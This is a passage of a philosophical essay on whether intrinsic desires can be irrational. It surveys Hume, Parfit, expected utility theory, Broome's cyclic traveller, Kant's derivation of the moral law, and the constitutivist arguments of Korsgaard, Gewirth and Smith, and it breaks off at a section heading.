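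Brandt also argued that people in fact prefer to have desires that pass the test, and that desires that fail it tend to make people worse off. He admitted that this would not persuade anyone who was uninterested in happiness or in avoiding inner conflict, and the sand-counter cares about neither. Its desire would probably pass the test anyway, since facts about sand or drowning swimmers would not put it off counting. Caligula's desire would pass too, because a vivid awareness of other people's suffering is just what he enjoys. Picturing Paul in pain might end Anna's malice or encourage it, depending on what she is like.

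### A saucer of mud

Elizabeth Anscombe gave the example of someone who wants a saucer of mud and cannot say what is good about having one. Richard Norman argued in *Reasons for Actions* (1971) that such a desire is unintelligible, and therefore irrational, unless the person can describe the mud in a way that shows why it is desirable. She might enjoy the smell, for instance. He concluded that when a want gives someone a reason, the reason is the desirable feature of the thing wanted, not the wanting.

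Hubin replies that "unintelligible" could mean several things. It might mean that we do not know what would satisfy the woman, whom he calls Scarlet, such as whether she wants to own the mud or to hold it. But she could clear this up by saying she wants to keep this particular saucer with her always.

Alternatively, we might know what Scarlet wants but be unable to sympathise. Learning that the mud came from her family's land and reminded her of home would help us do so. But Hubin thinks that whether others can sympathise has no bearing on whether Scarlet has a reason to get what she wants.

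Finally, Norman might mean that nothing further justifies the desire. Hubin agrees, but says this is true of every intrinsic desire, including the desire to avoid pain. Biology can explain why almost everyone wants to avoid pain, but Hubin denies that this kind of explanation justifies the desire.

Parfit would not accept the comparison between pain and mud. He thought that the way pain feels justifies wanting to avoid it, and that nothing similar justifies wanting a saucer of mud. Hubin could reply that describing how pain feels only tells us more exactly what people want to avoid. Examples are unlikely to settle this. Shemmer (2013) notes in *Self-Governance, Reasons and Self-Determination* that Humeans have different intuitions about them, and recalls that John Rawls saw nothing irrational in a life devoted mainly to counting blades of grass.

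### Arbitrary lines

Parfit thought the clearest cases of irrational concern were those in which someone draws an arbitrary line. One of his characters gives generously to flood victims who live less than a mile from his home, but nothing to those a mile and a quarter away. Another cares only half as much about anything that will happen to him more than a year from now. He would rather have three weeks of pain in thirteen months than two weeks of pain in eleven months, because he counts the three weeks as only one and a half.

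These attitudes are exaggerated versions of common ones. Many people care more about their own community than about strangers, and more about the near future than about the distant future. Parfit thought the common attitudes easier to defend, because people who hold them don't suddenly care half as much about the fifty-third week as about the fifty-second. But he was not satisfied with the common bias towards the near future either. In an interview, Parfit (1995) said that we have a reason not to postpone an ordeal if postponing it would make it worse, and no reason to postpone it just because it would then come later.

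Hubin objects that things are arbitrary only from some point of view. Whether a pain is mine or yours may be arbitrary from the moral point of view, but it matters a great deal from the prudential one. Indifference to future Tuesdays is certainly arbitrary from the prudential point of view, but to show that it is irrational, Parfit would have to show that reason requires us to adopt that point of view.

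Hubin also thinks that Parfit asks too much of the man. If the man could give a reason for his indifference, for instance that Tuesdays were special in some way, the indifference would depend on another desire and would no longer be basic. We cannot give reasons of that kind for our own intrinsic desires either. Parfit would answer that we can, by pointing to what agony is like, but this answer relies on the premise that Hubin rejects.

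Hubin adds that even if there were an objective standard of what is worth wanting, it might be better to call a desire that fell short of it "mistaken" than "irrational". A false belief can be rational if the evidence supports it. This is a fair point about someone who has never been in agony and underestimates how bad it is. It applies less well to Parfit's man, who knows exactly what agony is like and may have been in agony on a past Tuesday. If facts about agony give people reasons, he resembles someone who ignores evidence he already has, and "irrational" seems the right word.

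Parfit later gave a more general argument, in *On What Matters* (2011), against the view that our desires provide our reasons. As Shemmer explains it, the argument is roughly as follows.

1. A desire gives us a reason to act only if we have a reason to have that desire.
2. We may want one thing for the sake of another, but every such chain begins with something we want for its own sake.
3. If all reasons come from desires, our only reason to have the desire at the beginning of the chain would have to come from that desire itself.
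4. But a desire cannot be a reason for having itself. For example, wanting to be in pain in the future gives nobody a reason to want that.
5. So the desire at the beginning of the chain gives us no reason to act, and neither do the desires that depend on it.

Shemmer accepts the first step but rejects the fourth. He argues that some desires give people reasons to keep them, provided the person endorses the desire, which roughly means having a policy of treating it as a source of reasons. Few people would endorse a desire for future pain, so such a desire gives most of us no reason to do anything. Shemmer thinks this explains why Parfit's claim about pain seems obvious, and that it makes our intuitions a poor guide to the unusual person who would endorse the desire. The explanation may be right, but it does not show that this person has a reason to go on wanting pain. Parfit's argument still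 depends on a judgement that his opponents do not share.

### What a Humean can say about malice

On the simplest Humean view, Anna's desire gives her some reason to hurt Paul. Hubin tries to explain why this sounds more appalling than it is. He discusses W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which Mr White uses a magic paw to wish for £200 to pay off his house, and gets the money because of an accident that kills his son. In Hubin's view, Mr White's desire to own his house outright did give him a reason to make the wish, but his desire for his son to live outweighed it so heavily that it would be odd to mention that reason. Anna's reason to hurt Paul may be outweighed in the same way, if she cares enough about being fair.

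Some desires seem to deserve no weight at all. Reitsma, in *How a Modern-Day Hume Can Reject a Desire Categorically*, considers a loving mother who is bathing her baby when she feels a sudden impulse to drown him. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought it preposterous to say that the impulse gives her even a weak reason to do it. Reitsma argues that Humeans can agree. The mother cares about being a certain kind of parent, and part of that ideal is refusing to give such impulses any weight when deciding what to do. Because she cares about the ideal, the impulse gives her no reason to act on it.

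This is an attractive account of what many people do with desires that horrify them, and Anna could disown her malice in the same way. But the impulse loses its force because of the mother's ideal. If someone else had the same impulse without that ideal, Reitsma's proposal would give us no grounds for denying that the impulse provided a reason. Caligula might even have an ideal of cruelty, and so give no weight to his occasional moments of pity.

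### What expected utility theory requires

Most Humeans accept that desires can be irrational in combination. The requirements that such combinations violate are called structural, because they concern how a person's attitudes fit together. Structural requirements on desire are looser than those on intention, since people can want incompatible things without being irrational. But someone who wants her toothache to stop, and sees that only a dentist can stop it, is incoherent if she has no desire at all to see one. As with intentions, the requirement is best read as having wide scope, so she could also comply by ceasing to want the toothache to stop.

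Expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk, states structural requirements on preferences precisely. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's version has four axioms. In its notation, A ≽ B means that the agent likes A at least as much as B, A ≻ B means that she prefers A, and A ∼ B means that she is indifferent. The expression pA + (1 − p)C stands for a gamble that gives her A with probability p and C otherwise.

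- **Completeness:** for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A.
- **Transitivity:** if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- **Continuity:** if A ≻ B ≻ C, then there is some probability p, between 0 and 1, such that B ∼ pA + (1 − p)C.
- **Independence:** A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C, for any C and any p greater than 0.

If an agent satisfies these axioms, we can assign a number, called a utility, to each outcome so that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. A gamble's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

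The converse matters more here. If we assign whatever numbers we like to outcomes and rank gambles by expected utility, the ranking will satisfy all four axioms. Completeness and transitivity hold because we can always put numbers in order. Continuity holds because we can set p = (u(B) − u(C)) / (u(A) − u(C)), where u is the utility. Independence holds because mixing A and B with C in the same proportion shrinks the difference between them but never reverses it.

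For example, let an outcome's utility be minus the number of units of pain on days other than Tuesday. Ten units on Tuesday then have a utility of 0, and one unit on Wednesday has a utility of −1. An agent with these utilities would accept the agony on Tuesday to avoid even a one-in-a-thousand chance of the mild pain on Wednesday, since that chance has an expected utility of −0.001. This is bizarre, but it breaks none of the axioms. Utility could also be the number of grains of sand counted or, for Caligula, the amount that other people suffer. If we change the sign of all Caligula's utilities, we get an agent who wants only to reduce suffering and who satisfies the axioms equally well.

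The axioms therefore restrict the pattern of someone's preferences but not what the preferences are about. Even the man who pays to move his operation and then pays to move it back satisfies them, because they apply to preferences at a single time, and he has one set of utilities on Monday and another on Tuesday. To criticise the change, we would need a further principle about keeping preferences stable.

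### Broome's traveller

A moderate Humean thinks that any preference is rational so long as it is consistent with the agent's other preferences. Broome (1993) argued in *Can a Humean be moderate?* that this position is unstable. He claimed that unless some preferences are irrational in themselves, requiring consistency rules out nothing that a person might choose.

His example is a traveller called Maurice, whose case Mamou (2018) sets out in detail in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*. Given a choice between staying at home and going to Rome, Maurice prefers to stay at home. He prefers Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. His preferences over home (H), Rome (R) and mountaineering (M) therefore form a cycle, H ≻ R ≻ M ≻ H, which violates transitivity.

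Maurice says that we have misdescribed his options. He would look like a coward if he stayed at home instead of going mountaineering, but not if he stayed at home instead of going to Rome. If we write these two outcomes as Hm and Hr, his preferences are Hr ≻ R ≻ M ≻ Hm and are no longer cyclic.

Redescriptions like this are often reasonable. In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, a guest chooses a big apple over an orange, an orange over a small apple, and a small apple over a big one. The guest makes the last choice out of politeness, to leave the big apple for the host, which is not irrational.

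But anyone can use the same method to explain away any cycle of preferences, even one that comes from confusion. Suppose we always describe an outcome partly by what the person turned down to get it. Maurice's three choices are then between Hr and Rh, between Rm and Mr, and between Mh and Hm. No outcome appears in more than one choice, so these preferences cannot violate transitivity.

Broome considers two ways to prevent this. We could count outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Or we could let people divide outcomes as finely as they like, but require them to be indifferent between outcomes unless the difference justifies a preference. Both rules imply that some preferences are irrational in themselves, however well they fit the person's other preferences. Broome concludes that a moderate Humean must either accept such a rule,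 and so stop being a Humean, or allow people to have any pattern of practical preferences.

James Dreier replied on behalf of Humeans that we should ask Maurice what he cares about. If he really minds turning down the mountains to stay at home, Hm and Hr are different outcomes for him and he is consistent. If he did not notice the cycle, or does not care which alternative he turned down, he is irrational. We do not have to decide whether looking like a coward is worth caring about.

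Dreier proposed to test this by asking Maurice to compare outcomes that he could never choose between, such as going mountaineering and staying at home when he could have gone to Rome. Mamou objects that this test can miss the concern that matters. He imagines Mauricette, whose preferences form the same cycle for a different reason. She loves skiing and prefers Rome to the mountains, but if she goes to Rome when she could have stayed at home, she feels homesick. Her concern is about Rome, so a question about different ways of staying at home will not reveal it. Mamou thinks that asking her about every possible pair of outcomes instead would demand too much.

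Mamou's own reply is that decision theory begins only after someone has described the options, and that it assumes the description includes everything the agent cares about. If Maurice cares about looking like a coward, the simple list of three destinations is incomplete. His preferences violate transitivity if the options are described by destination alone, but not if the description includes looking like a coward, and decision theory isn't meant to settle which description is right. Mamou concedes that an opponent of Hume might raise the objection again at the earlier stage, when we decide how to describe the options.

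A Humean can still use Dreier's basic idea without his test. On this view, the right description is the one that includes whatever the agent cares about, whether or not it is worth caring about. Transitivity then forbids cyclic preferences in people who care only about the destination. The drawback is that Maurice's choices alone can never show that he is inconsistent. We also need to know what he cares about, and he might deceive us or himself about that. But we usually rely on more than choices when we judge whether someone is consistent, so it seems a moderate Humean can accept this drawback.

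Even if we accept Broome's first rule, it may not help an objectivist much. Consider a man who is consistently indifferent to pain on Tuesdays. He prefers 10 units of pain on Tuesday to 1 unit on Wednesday, and he prefers 1 unit on Wednesday to 10 units on Wednesday. If the date cannot justify a preference, the rule counts the two outcomes with 10 units as the same. The man then prefers 10 units to 1 and 1 unit to 10, which violates transitivity. But we can apply the rule this way only if we already agree with Parfit that the date is no reason for preferring one pain to another.

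The rules would be even less use against Caligula. They specify when people must be indifferent between outcomes, and nobody thinks he should be indifferent between more suffering and less. He prefers more when he should prefer less, and to call that irrational we would need a principle for judging which outcome is worse.

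## Whether the moral law binds every rational agent

Kant's formula of humanity would condemn Caligula's aim, because it forbids anyone to use other people's pain as entertainment. But until the last section of the *Groundwork*, Kant had worked out only what a categorical imperative would require if there were one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to analysing the concept of a unicorn, which doesn't show whether there are any unicorns. Analysing the concept of duty likewise doesn't show whether anyone has duties. Kant therefore turned from the concept of duty to the kind of being that is supposed to have duties.

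### From freedom to the moral law

The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A rational being with a will can act only "under the idea of freedom", which means that it has to regard its choices as its own. For practical purposes, such a being really is free.
2. A free will can act without alien causes determining what it does, and these include the agent's own inclinations.
3. A will is a kind of cause, and every cause works according to some law. So a free will must have a law.
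4. Neither nature nor inclination can give it this law, because alien causes would then determine it after all.
5. So a free will gives itself its law, which Kant called autonomy.
6. To be a law to oneself is to act only on maxims that one could also will as universal laws, and this is the categorical imperative.
7. So the categorical imperative binds every rational being with a will.

Kant defended the first step by considering judgement. Suppose a juror concludes that a witness is lying. If she came to think that her headache had caused this opinion, she could no longer regard it as her verdict on the evidence. Kant thought that people who reason must see themselves as the source of their principles, whether they are deciding what to believe or what to do. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of the will and the highest good* quotes his claim that a being who cannot act except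 under the idea of freedom is subject to the same laws as one who really is free. He did not claim to have proved that anyone is free.

The third step is less obvious, since we might expect a free will to have no law. In *The concept of freedom is the key to the explanation of the autonomy of the will*, the passage that opens the section, Kant called a lawless free will "an absurdity". Presumably he thought that if someone's choices followed no principle, they would be random events that she could not regard as hers.

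Critics have objected most to the next step in the argument. Suppose a man considers several principles to live by and decides always to do whatever will give him the most pleasure. No craving forced him to choose this principle, and he could have chosen another. On Kant's own account, an inclination moves a free person only if she incorporates it into a maxim, and this man has incorporated all of his. He has given himself a law, even though it is a law of serving his inclinations. So even if inclination cannot be the source of a free will's law, it might still supply the law's content.

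Kant could ask why the man chose this principle. If he chose it because he likes pleasure, his choice was based on inclination, and if he had no reason, it was arbitrary. But someone who adopts the categorical imperative faces the same question. Kant answered that once we set aside everything an agent might want, only the form of a universal law remains. He also used this inference to derive the formula of universal law, and critics such as Aune have objected to it there.

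Korsgaard, who defends a version of Kant's argument in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), agrees that the argument does not establish morality by itself. She thinks it shows that a free will needs some law, but not what the law must cover. Someone whose law is to act on the desire of the moment is a wanton, and someone whose law covers the interests of his whole life is an egoist. The law is the moral law only if it covers every rational being.

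Kant also concluded that a free will and a will under moral laws are the same. If "under" meant "obedient to", nobody could freely do wrong. Sidgwick complained that Kant used "freedom" both for the power to choose between right and wrong and for something people have only when they choose rationally. Kant can avoid this by taking "under moral laws" to mean "subject to them", as a thief is subject to the law against theft. But then he needs to show that the man who lives for pleasure is subject to a law he has not adopted.

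Kant worried that his argument was circular, because we might think of ourselves as free only because we already believe in moral obligations, and then derive those obligations from our freedom. He answered that we regard ourselves from two standpoints. As part of the world we perceive, we are bodies, and natural causes determine what we do. But we also find in ourselves a capacity to reason, which is active by itself, and he thought this entitles us to see ourselves as members of an "intelligible world" in which we are free. Kant added that even the worst scoundrel, if he is used to reasoning at all, wishes he were honest and kind when shown examples of honesty and kindness.

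Many readers are reluctant to accept the intelligible world, since Kant held that we can know nothing about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a more modest reading, on which the two worlds are two ways of thinking about the same one. A psychologist studying Anna's grudge against Paul looks for its causes, but Anna has to decide whether to clear his name, so she must look for reasons. This reading is easier to accept and explains why Anna has to look for reasons, but it doesn't explain why she has to find moral ones.

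### The fact of reason

Three years later, in the *Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant wrote that no deduction could prove the moral law and that it did not need one. He called our consciousness of the law a "fact of reason". Kleingeld, in *Moral consciousness and the 'fact of reason'*, points out that Kant introduced this idea while arguing that pure reason is practical, in a brief remark between his statement of the fundamental law and his main conclusion.

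Kant argued from freedom to the moral law in the *Groundwork*, but he reversed the argument in the *Critique of Practical Reason*, writing in the preface that a law of practical reason proves the reality of freedom. He gives the example of a man whose prince orders him to give false evidence. The man recognises that he ought to refuse, and so discovers that he could. Most commentators infer that Kant had come to think his earlier argument failed, though he never said so, and a few deny that he changed his mind.

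Kant had a good reason for the change. He believed that nobody could have theoretical knowledge of freedom, so freedom was a poor starting point for a proof. But Bondarchuk (2018), in *Self-Consciousness in Kant's Moral Philosophy*, reports that some commentators see the new approach as a retreat to the dogmatism that Kant had attacked in the *Critique of Pure Reason*. Bondarchuk defends Kant, arguing that the doctrine expresses the commitments of his critical method.

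Kant claimed that the moral law holds for all rational beings, but his evidence was something of which "we" are conscious. Even if every human being were conscious of it, that would not show that every possible rational agent must be. Perhaps Kant thought it was confused to demand a proof of the moral law, since not everything can be proved. Someone who asked for an argument that she should follow valid arguments, for example, could not get one that she had any reason to accept. But nearly everyone who reasons relies on valid arguments, whereas someone might say that he had never noticed a moral law in himself, or that what he had noticed was the voice of his parents.

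### Etiquette and authority

In *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972), Philippa Foot argued that people who take moral requirements to be categorical confuse whether a requirement applies to someone with whether that person has a reason to follow it. In her view, "You should not lie" still applies to a liar who doesn't care about honesty, but this doesn't show that everyone has a reason not to lie, regardless of what they want.

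Foot replied that the same is true of rules of etiquette. One such rule was that an invitation written in the third person should receive an answer in the third person. The rule still applies to a guest who thinks it is nonsense, but he may have no reason to follow it. So a "should" can apply to people regardless of what they want without giving all of them a reason to comply.

Anyone can invent a rule that applies to all rational agents. The rule "Every rational being must touch wood at noon" has no exception for people who dislike wood, and anyone who fails to touch wood at noon breaks it. But the rule has no authority, because breaking it doesn't make anyone unreasonable. Kant needs the moral law to have authority over all rational agents as well as to apply to them.

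Foot suspected that moral rules seem to have this authority because we teach them so strictly. She wrote that someone who sees no reason to obey them "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency". She did not think this made morality pointless, since people who care about justice can serve it as volunteers rather than conscripts. Foot later abandoned this position and came to think that acting well is part of practical rationality.

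Her objection does not refute Kant's argument from freedom, because he tried to explain where the law gets its authority and never relied on the grammar of moral language. It does more damage to his appeal to a fact of reason. If a strict upbringing would make people feel bound by the law whether or not they were, the feeling is weak evidence that they are.

Some philosophers have since tried to derive the moral law's authority from agency itself. Their view, called constitutivism, is that some requirements bind every agent because complying with them, or being committed to them, is part of being an agent.

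### Korsgaard on practical identity

Korsgaard starts from the fact that people can step back from their desires. For example, Anna may want to skip her violin practice this evening, but she can ask whether that desire is a reason to skip it. If she practises, it may be because she is a violinist and could not respect herself as one otherwise. Being a violinist would then be what Korsgaard calls a "practical identity", a description under which someone values herself and finds her life worth living.

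1. A reflective agent needs reasons to act, and she finds them in her practical identities, such as being a violinist, a mother or a citizen.
2. She could give up any of these, but if she gave them all up she would have no reason to do anything.
3. So she has a reason to have some practical identity. This reason comes from being human, since a human being is a reflective animal who needs reasons to act.
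4. She can treat it as a reason only if she values her own humanity.
5. Reasons are public, meaning that they are not reasons for one person alone.
6. So she must value other people's humanity as well as her own.

Stern's *The Value of Humanity* (2011) discusses this as a transcendental argument. Such an argument starts from something an opponent cannot avoid doing, here acting for reasons, and is meant to show what else the opponent must therefore accept.

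The political philosopher G. A. Cohen, in a reply published with Korsgaard's lectures, imagined a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour. When the code requires something hideous and he does not feel like doing it, he makes himself do it because he could not live with himself if he refused. He steps back from an inclination, consults his practical identity and concludes that he must act, so by Korsgaard's account he seems to be under an obligation as real as anyone's obligation to keep a promise.

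Korsgaard accepted that the Mafioso is, in a sense, obligated by his code. But she argued that a person who reflects should keep going until no further question remains. If he did, he would ask why he needs an identity at all, discover that he must value humanity, and see that he has a deeper obligation to give up his way of life.

This reply is fair if the rest of the argument works, but the rest has its own problems. Anna may need her humanity in order to value anything else, yet not value her humanity for its own sake, just as a singer needs lungs but may not value them for their own sake. Saying that her humanity gives value to the things she chooses does not help, because something can confer a status it lacks, as when an unmarried registrar makes two people married. Erkan (2025), in *A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy's Objective Value*, tries to rebuild this part of the argument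 in light of criticisms by Andrea Sangiovanni, Paul Guyer and Rae Langton. On Erkan's account of Korsgaard, valuing a goal means committing oneself to it and so forming a care, which depends on the valuer's ability to confer value. This connects valuing more closely with the valuer, but a critic could still grant that the ability is necessary and ask why it must matter in itself.

The Mafioso might accept everything up to the fourth step. He can value his own capacity to live by a code, and even admire the same capacity in the rivals he kills. Korsgaard agreed that consistency alone would not stop him, since it shows only that a rival's humanity matters to the rival as the Mafioso's matters to the Mafioso. She therefore appealed to Wittgenstein's argument that nobody could have a language only they could understand, and claimed that reasons are similarly public. If a stranger shouts "You're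 standing on my foot!", we normally treat his pain as a reason to move, rather than hearing his words as mere noise.

Ben-Moshe (2023) notes that critics think Korsgaard's argument shows only that reasons are not essentially private, and it doesn't follow that they are essentially public. We can understand why a chess player has a reason to threaten our queen without having any reason to help. Ben-Moshe defends a qualified version of Korsgaard's conclusion by drawing on Adam Smith's moral philosophy, in which sympathy plays a large part. But if the defence depends on sympathy, it is hard to see how it could apply to a rational agent that has none.

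### Gewirth on what an agent must claim

In *Reason and Morality* (1978), Alan Gewirth tried to derive morality without relying on how people see themselves. He put his argument in the first person because it concerns what any agent must accept to avoid contradiction.

1. I act for a purpose, so I regard that purpose as good.
2. I cannot successfully pursue purposes without freedom and well-being. (Well-being here includes such things as life and health.)
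3. So I must have freedom and well-being.
4. If I denied that I had a right to them, I would be accepting that other people may take them away, which contradicts the third step. So I must claim a right to them.
5. I need them simply because I am an agent with purposes, so that is my ground for claiming the right.
6. The same ground supports the same right for every other agent with purposes.
7. So I contradict myself if I interfere with other agents' freedom and well-being.

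The fifth step prevents Anna from basing her right on a trait that would exclude most people, such as being a gifted violinist. If she did, she would have to admit that she would lose the right if she injured her hand, although she would need her freedom and well-being just as much.

Many critics think the argument goes wrong in moving from "I must have" to "I have a right". A hiker must have her life to do anything at all, and she will do what she can to stop a bear from taking it, but this doesn't commit her to thinking that the bear violates her rights. People, unlike bears, can understand a claim, but she can still be determined to resist them without believing that they have a reason to hold back. Bernard Williams made a similar objection in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), arguing that someone can want others to leave him alone without thinking of himself as laying down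 rules for everybody.

Gewirth thought that the agent's claim begins as a prudential one, made from the standpoint of the agent's own purposes. Suppose Anna says that, given her purposes, other people must leave her free. If she generalises this, she has to agree that, given Paul's purposes, other people must leave Paul free. She can agree without having a reason to leave him free herself, just as a chess player can agree that her opponent must protect his king without having to protect it for him. To get a rule that restrains Anna, Gewirth needs her first claim to mean that other people have a reason to leave her free, whatever their own purposes are. Generalising that claim would give her a reason to leave Paul free, but needing her freedom does not commit her to it.

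### Smith on what an ideal agent must want

Michael Smith has given up the idea that argument would bring all ideal reasoners to want the same things. He now starts from what an agent is. In *A constitutivist theory of reasons* (2013), he borrows Judith Jarvis Thomson's idea that some kinds of thing have a standard of success that comes from being that kind of thing. A good toaster browns bread without burning it, and a good burglar does not get caught, but nothing counts as a good smudge. Smith thinks that agents, like toasters and burglars, have such a standard. Calling someone a good agent in this sense is not yet moral praise.

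1. An agent is a being that can know the world it lives in and realise its desires there.
2. An ideal agent fully has and exercises both capacities, and does so robustly, which means that it would still do so if its circumstances or its other desires were different.
3. If an ideal agent could have any intrinsic desires whatever, the two capacities could conflict.
4. An intrinsic desire not to interfere with its own capacities, and another to make sure that it keeps them, would prevent this conflict better than anything else. So an ideal agent has these desires.
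5. An agent stands to other people much as she stands to her own later self. So an ideal agent also desires to help other agents to have these capacities, and not to interfere when they exercise them.
6. What an agent has reason to do depends on what her ideal counterpart would want.
7. So every agent has reason to help and not to interfere, whatever she happens to want.

A mother who wants to believe that her son is innocent, whether or not he is, illustrates the third step. To satisfy this desire she must keep the belief whatever the evidence shows, but to know the truth she must follow the evidence. If she had a stronger desire not to interfere with her own search for knowledge, she would follow the evidence, and the conflict would disappear.

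Smith thinks many familiar duties follow from the two desires. In one of his examples, a young man promises to meet a friend at the cinema but stays home because he does not feel like going. He has led her to believe something false and spoiled her evening, since she would otherwise have spent it on something she could actually do.

In *The Ethics of Agency*, Smith (2025) puts more weight on vulnerability. Anna's hold on her capacities is fragile if she keeps them only because other people happen not to want to deceive or obstruct her, or only because she happened not to want to sabotage herself last year. He concludes that ideal agents must live among other ideal agents, all of whom want everyone to have these capacities and want not to interfere with anyone.

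In the 2013 version, the desires to help and not to interfere override every other desire. In the 2025 version, an agent also has a reason to do whatever she wants, and this reason sometimes outweighs the moral ones. Smith now accepts that the moral reasons are vague. Pains range from extreme agony to the faintest twinge, and there is no exact point in that range at which causing pain begins to interfere with someone's agency. He suggests that people may have to settle such matters partly by agreeing on social rules.

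Korsgaard's argument is about what an agent must value, and Gewirth's is about what an agent must claim. Smith makes the most direct claim about intrinsic desires, because he holds that an agent who lacks these two desires can be rationally criticised for that alone. The sand-counter lacks both, so Smith would criticise it even if it never had the chance to save a swimmer or deceive a warden.

It is less clear what Smith should say about Anna. She could have the desire not to interfere with people and still want Paul to suffer. On the 2013 version, she could satisfy her malice only in ways that did not interfere with anyone, so it would seldom do Paul much harm. On the 2025 version, her malice might give her some reason to hurt him, although her reason not to interfere would normally outweigh it. So Smith's argument, if it succeeds, shows that some intrinsic desires are compulsory, but not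 obviously that any are forbidden.

### Bukoski's objections

Bukoski (2016) objects to several of these steps in *A Critique of Smith's Constitutivism*. Lindeman, in *Functional Constitutivism's Misunderstood Resources*, sets out his objections and answers them on Smith's behalf, though she is not convinced that Smith's project succeeds.

One objection is that Smith uses "ideal" in two senses. In the early steps of his argument, an ideal agent is an excellent example of its kind, like an excellent toaster. But his theory of reasons was originally about what a fully rational version of the agent would want. Even if an excellent agent must want to help people, a fully rational one might not. Lindeman replies that a fully rational agent should not depend on luck for her true beliefs about what is desirable. Without desires that protect her own thinking, she might undermine it, and would then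 be right about what is desirable only by luck. This is a good reason for her to want to protect her own capacities. Whether it also gives her a reason to protect other people's depends on the argument's step from oneself to others.

Bukoski also asks why an ideal agent has to preserve itself, since a good missile destroys itself when it reaches its target. Lindeman answers that an agent's job, unlike a missile's, is never finished. She relies on Kieran Setiya's distinction between activities that aim at an end point, such as telling a joke, and activities that do not, such as spending time with friends or caring for one's family. But Smith said that agents realise their desires whatever those desires are for, and some intrinsic desires do have an end point. The sand-counter, for example, has nothing left to do once it has counted every grain on its beach. Lindeman could reply that realising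 desires in general has no end point, even if this desire does. Still, it is hard to see what would be wrong with an agent that wanted only one thing, got it, and then ceased to be an agent.

The most important objection concerns the fifth step. Bukoski denies that other people are relevantly like one's future self, and suspects that Smith can treat them as alike only by assuming the impartiality he wants to prove. Lindeman replies that Smith needs only two similarities. Anna can affect other people's future capacities as well as her own, and she depends on other people as well as on her past self. She will probably never depend on a particular stranger in another country, but she might. An ideal agent must have whatever she could possibly need to remain ideal, so she must want to help anyone she could possibly depend on.

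One problem with this reply is that any stranger might also turn out to be a threat. If what matters is Anna's security in every possible situation, she seems to have as much reason to want strangers to be weak as to want them to be capable. Smith would answer that an agent who relies on being more powerful than others is fragile, because she might not have been more powerful, and that she would be safer if they were ideal agents who did not want to interfere with her. But this is a point about what other people should want, since Anna is safe if everyone else wants not to interfere with her, whether or not she wants not to interfere with them. Gewirth's argument has a similar gap between needing other people's restraint and having to show restraint oneself.

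In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith offers a way round this by comparing whole theories of what an ideal agent is. He prefers the theory on which ideal agents most robustly do what they have reason to do. A theory that requires everyone to help and not to interfere does better than Hume's by this measure, and posits nothing more mysterious. The comparison is fair as far as it goes, but a Humean can ask why robustness should count for so much. We achieve it partly by stipulating that ideal agents have good neighbours, and hostile neighbours can endanger an agent who is not at fault.

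### Why be an agent?

Even if one of these arguments shows that nobody can be an agent without some commitment to morality, David Enoch asked in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006) why anyone should care about being an agent. He imagined a "shmagent", which is very like an agent but lacks whatever aim or commitment is supposed to make something an agent. If someone objects that the shmagent is not really acting, it can reply that it is content with shmacting. Similarly, the rules of chess require a player to move her bishop diagonally, but they give her no reason to do so unless she has some reason to play.

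The usual reply is that people can give up chess but cannot give up agency. Luca Ferrero develops it in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency* (2009). Agency differs from other activities because we have to be agents to take part in any of them. Anyone who asks whether to be an agent is also already exercising agency, since she is looking for a reason and is prepared to act on it. She could kill herself, but deciding to do so would also exercise agency. So the shmagent cannot ask from outside agency why it should be an agent, whereas someone who does not play chess can ask why she should start.

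Enoch objects that something can be inescapable without having authority. If a person could not stop playing chess, it would not follow that she had a reason to win. She might play badly on purpose, or play well and wonder why it mattered. Defenders can reply that she is comparing chess with other things she cares about, and that nobody can compare agency with anything from a standpoint outside it. That seems right, and it may show that we cannot sensibly reject every standard of agency at once. But it does not establish which standards are part of agency. A footnote in *Constitutivism and Inescapable Agency* mentions this separate worry, that the constitutive features of agency might be necessary but not sufficient for deriving specific principles.

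The reply is strongest when agency is defined minimally. If an agent is just something that has ends and chooses means to them, then the sand-counter is an agent and cannot avoid choosing means, but this does not require it to rescue the swimmer. If instead an agent must value humanity, then the sand-counter is only a shmagent and can go on counting as efficiently as before.

Smith tries to avoid this choice. He sets a low standard for being an agent and a high one for being an ideal agent, so he can count the sand-counter as an agent, though a poor one. He also has a separate theory of how reasons depend on what ideal agents want, so he need not claim that a standard has authority merely because it is inescapable. Enoch examines this version of constitutivism in a later chapter, *Constitutivism: On Rabbits, Hats, and Holy Grails*, and grants that, if Smith is right, it is in a better position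 than earlier versions to answer such objections.

The idea that a thing's kind determines what counts as a good example of it is much older than constitutivism. *Agency as Normative Kind* (2025) argues that constitutivism is Aristotle's approach to ethics in new terminology. If so, constitutivists face a question that people have long put to Aristotelians: why should someone who belongs to a kind care about being a good example of it? In one of Smith's own examples, parasites are better or worse as parasites depending on how well they feed themselves at their host's expense. If a parasite could think and felt sorry for its host, it might reasonably decide to be a bad parasite, even though it could not stop being one.

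## Kant on beings that reason only about means

In a footnote to the first part of the *Religion*, Kant described a being rather like the sand-counter. He wrote that a being's having reason by no means implies that its reason can determine its will unconditionally, just by recognising that a maxim is fit to be a universal law. He added, "at least, not so far as we can see".

He then imagined "the most rational mortal being in the world". This being might still need objects of desire to move it to act. It might reason perfectly about how to satisfy its desires as fully as possible overall, and about the means of doing so, without ever suspecting that a moral law exists. The word "mortal" comes from the translators. Kant wrote *Weltwesen*, literally "world-being", which Jonathan Bennett leaves in German in his translation, *Religion within the Limits of Bare Reason* (2013), because Bennett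 was not sure quite what Kant meant. So the remark may also cover a being that nothing can injure.

Kant added that if the moral law did not come to us from within, no amount of reasoning would enable us to think it up or win our will over to it. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to argue the sand-counter into morality. Korsgaard, Gewirth and Smith all try to show that things agents do anyway, such as pursuing purposes, commit them to morality. If Kant was right, a being could pursue its purposes brilliantly without being committed to morality.

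### Humanity and personality

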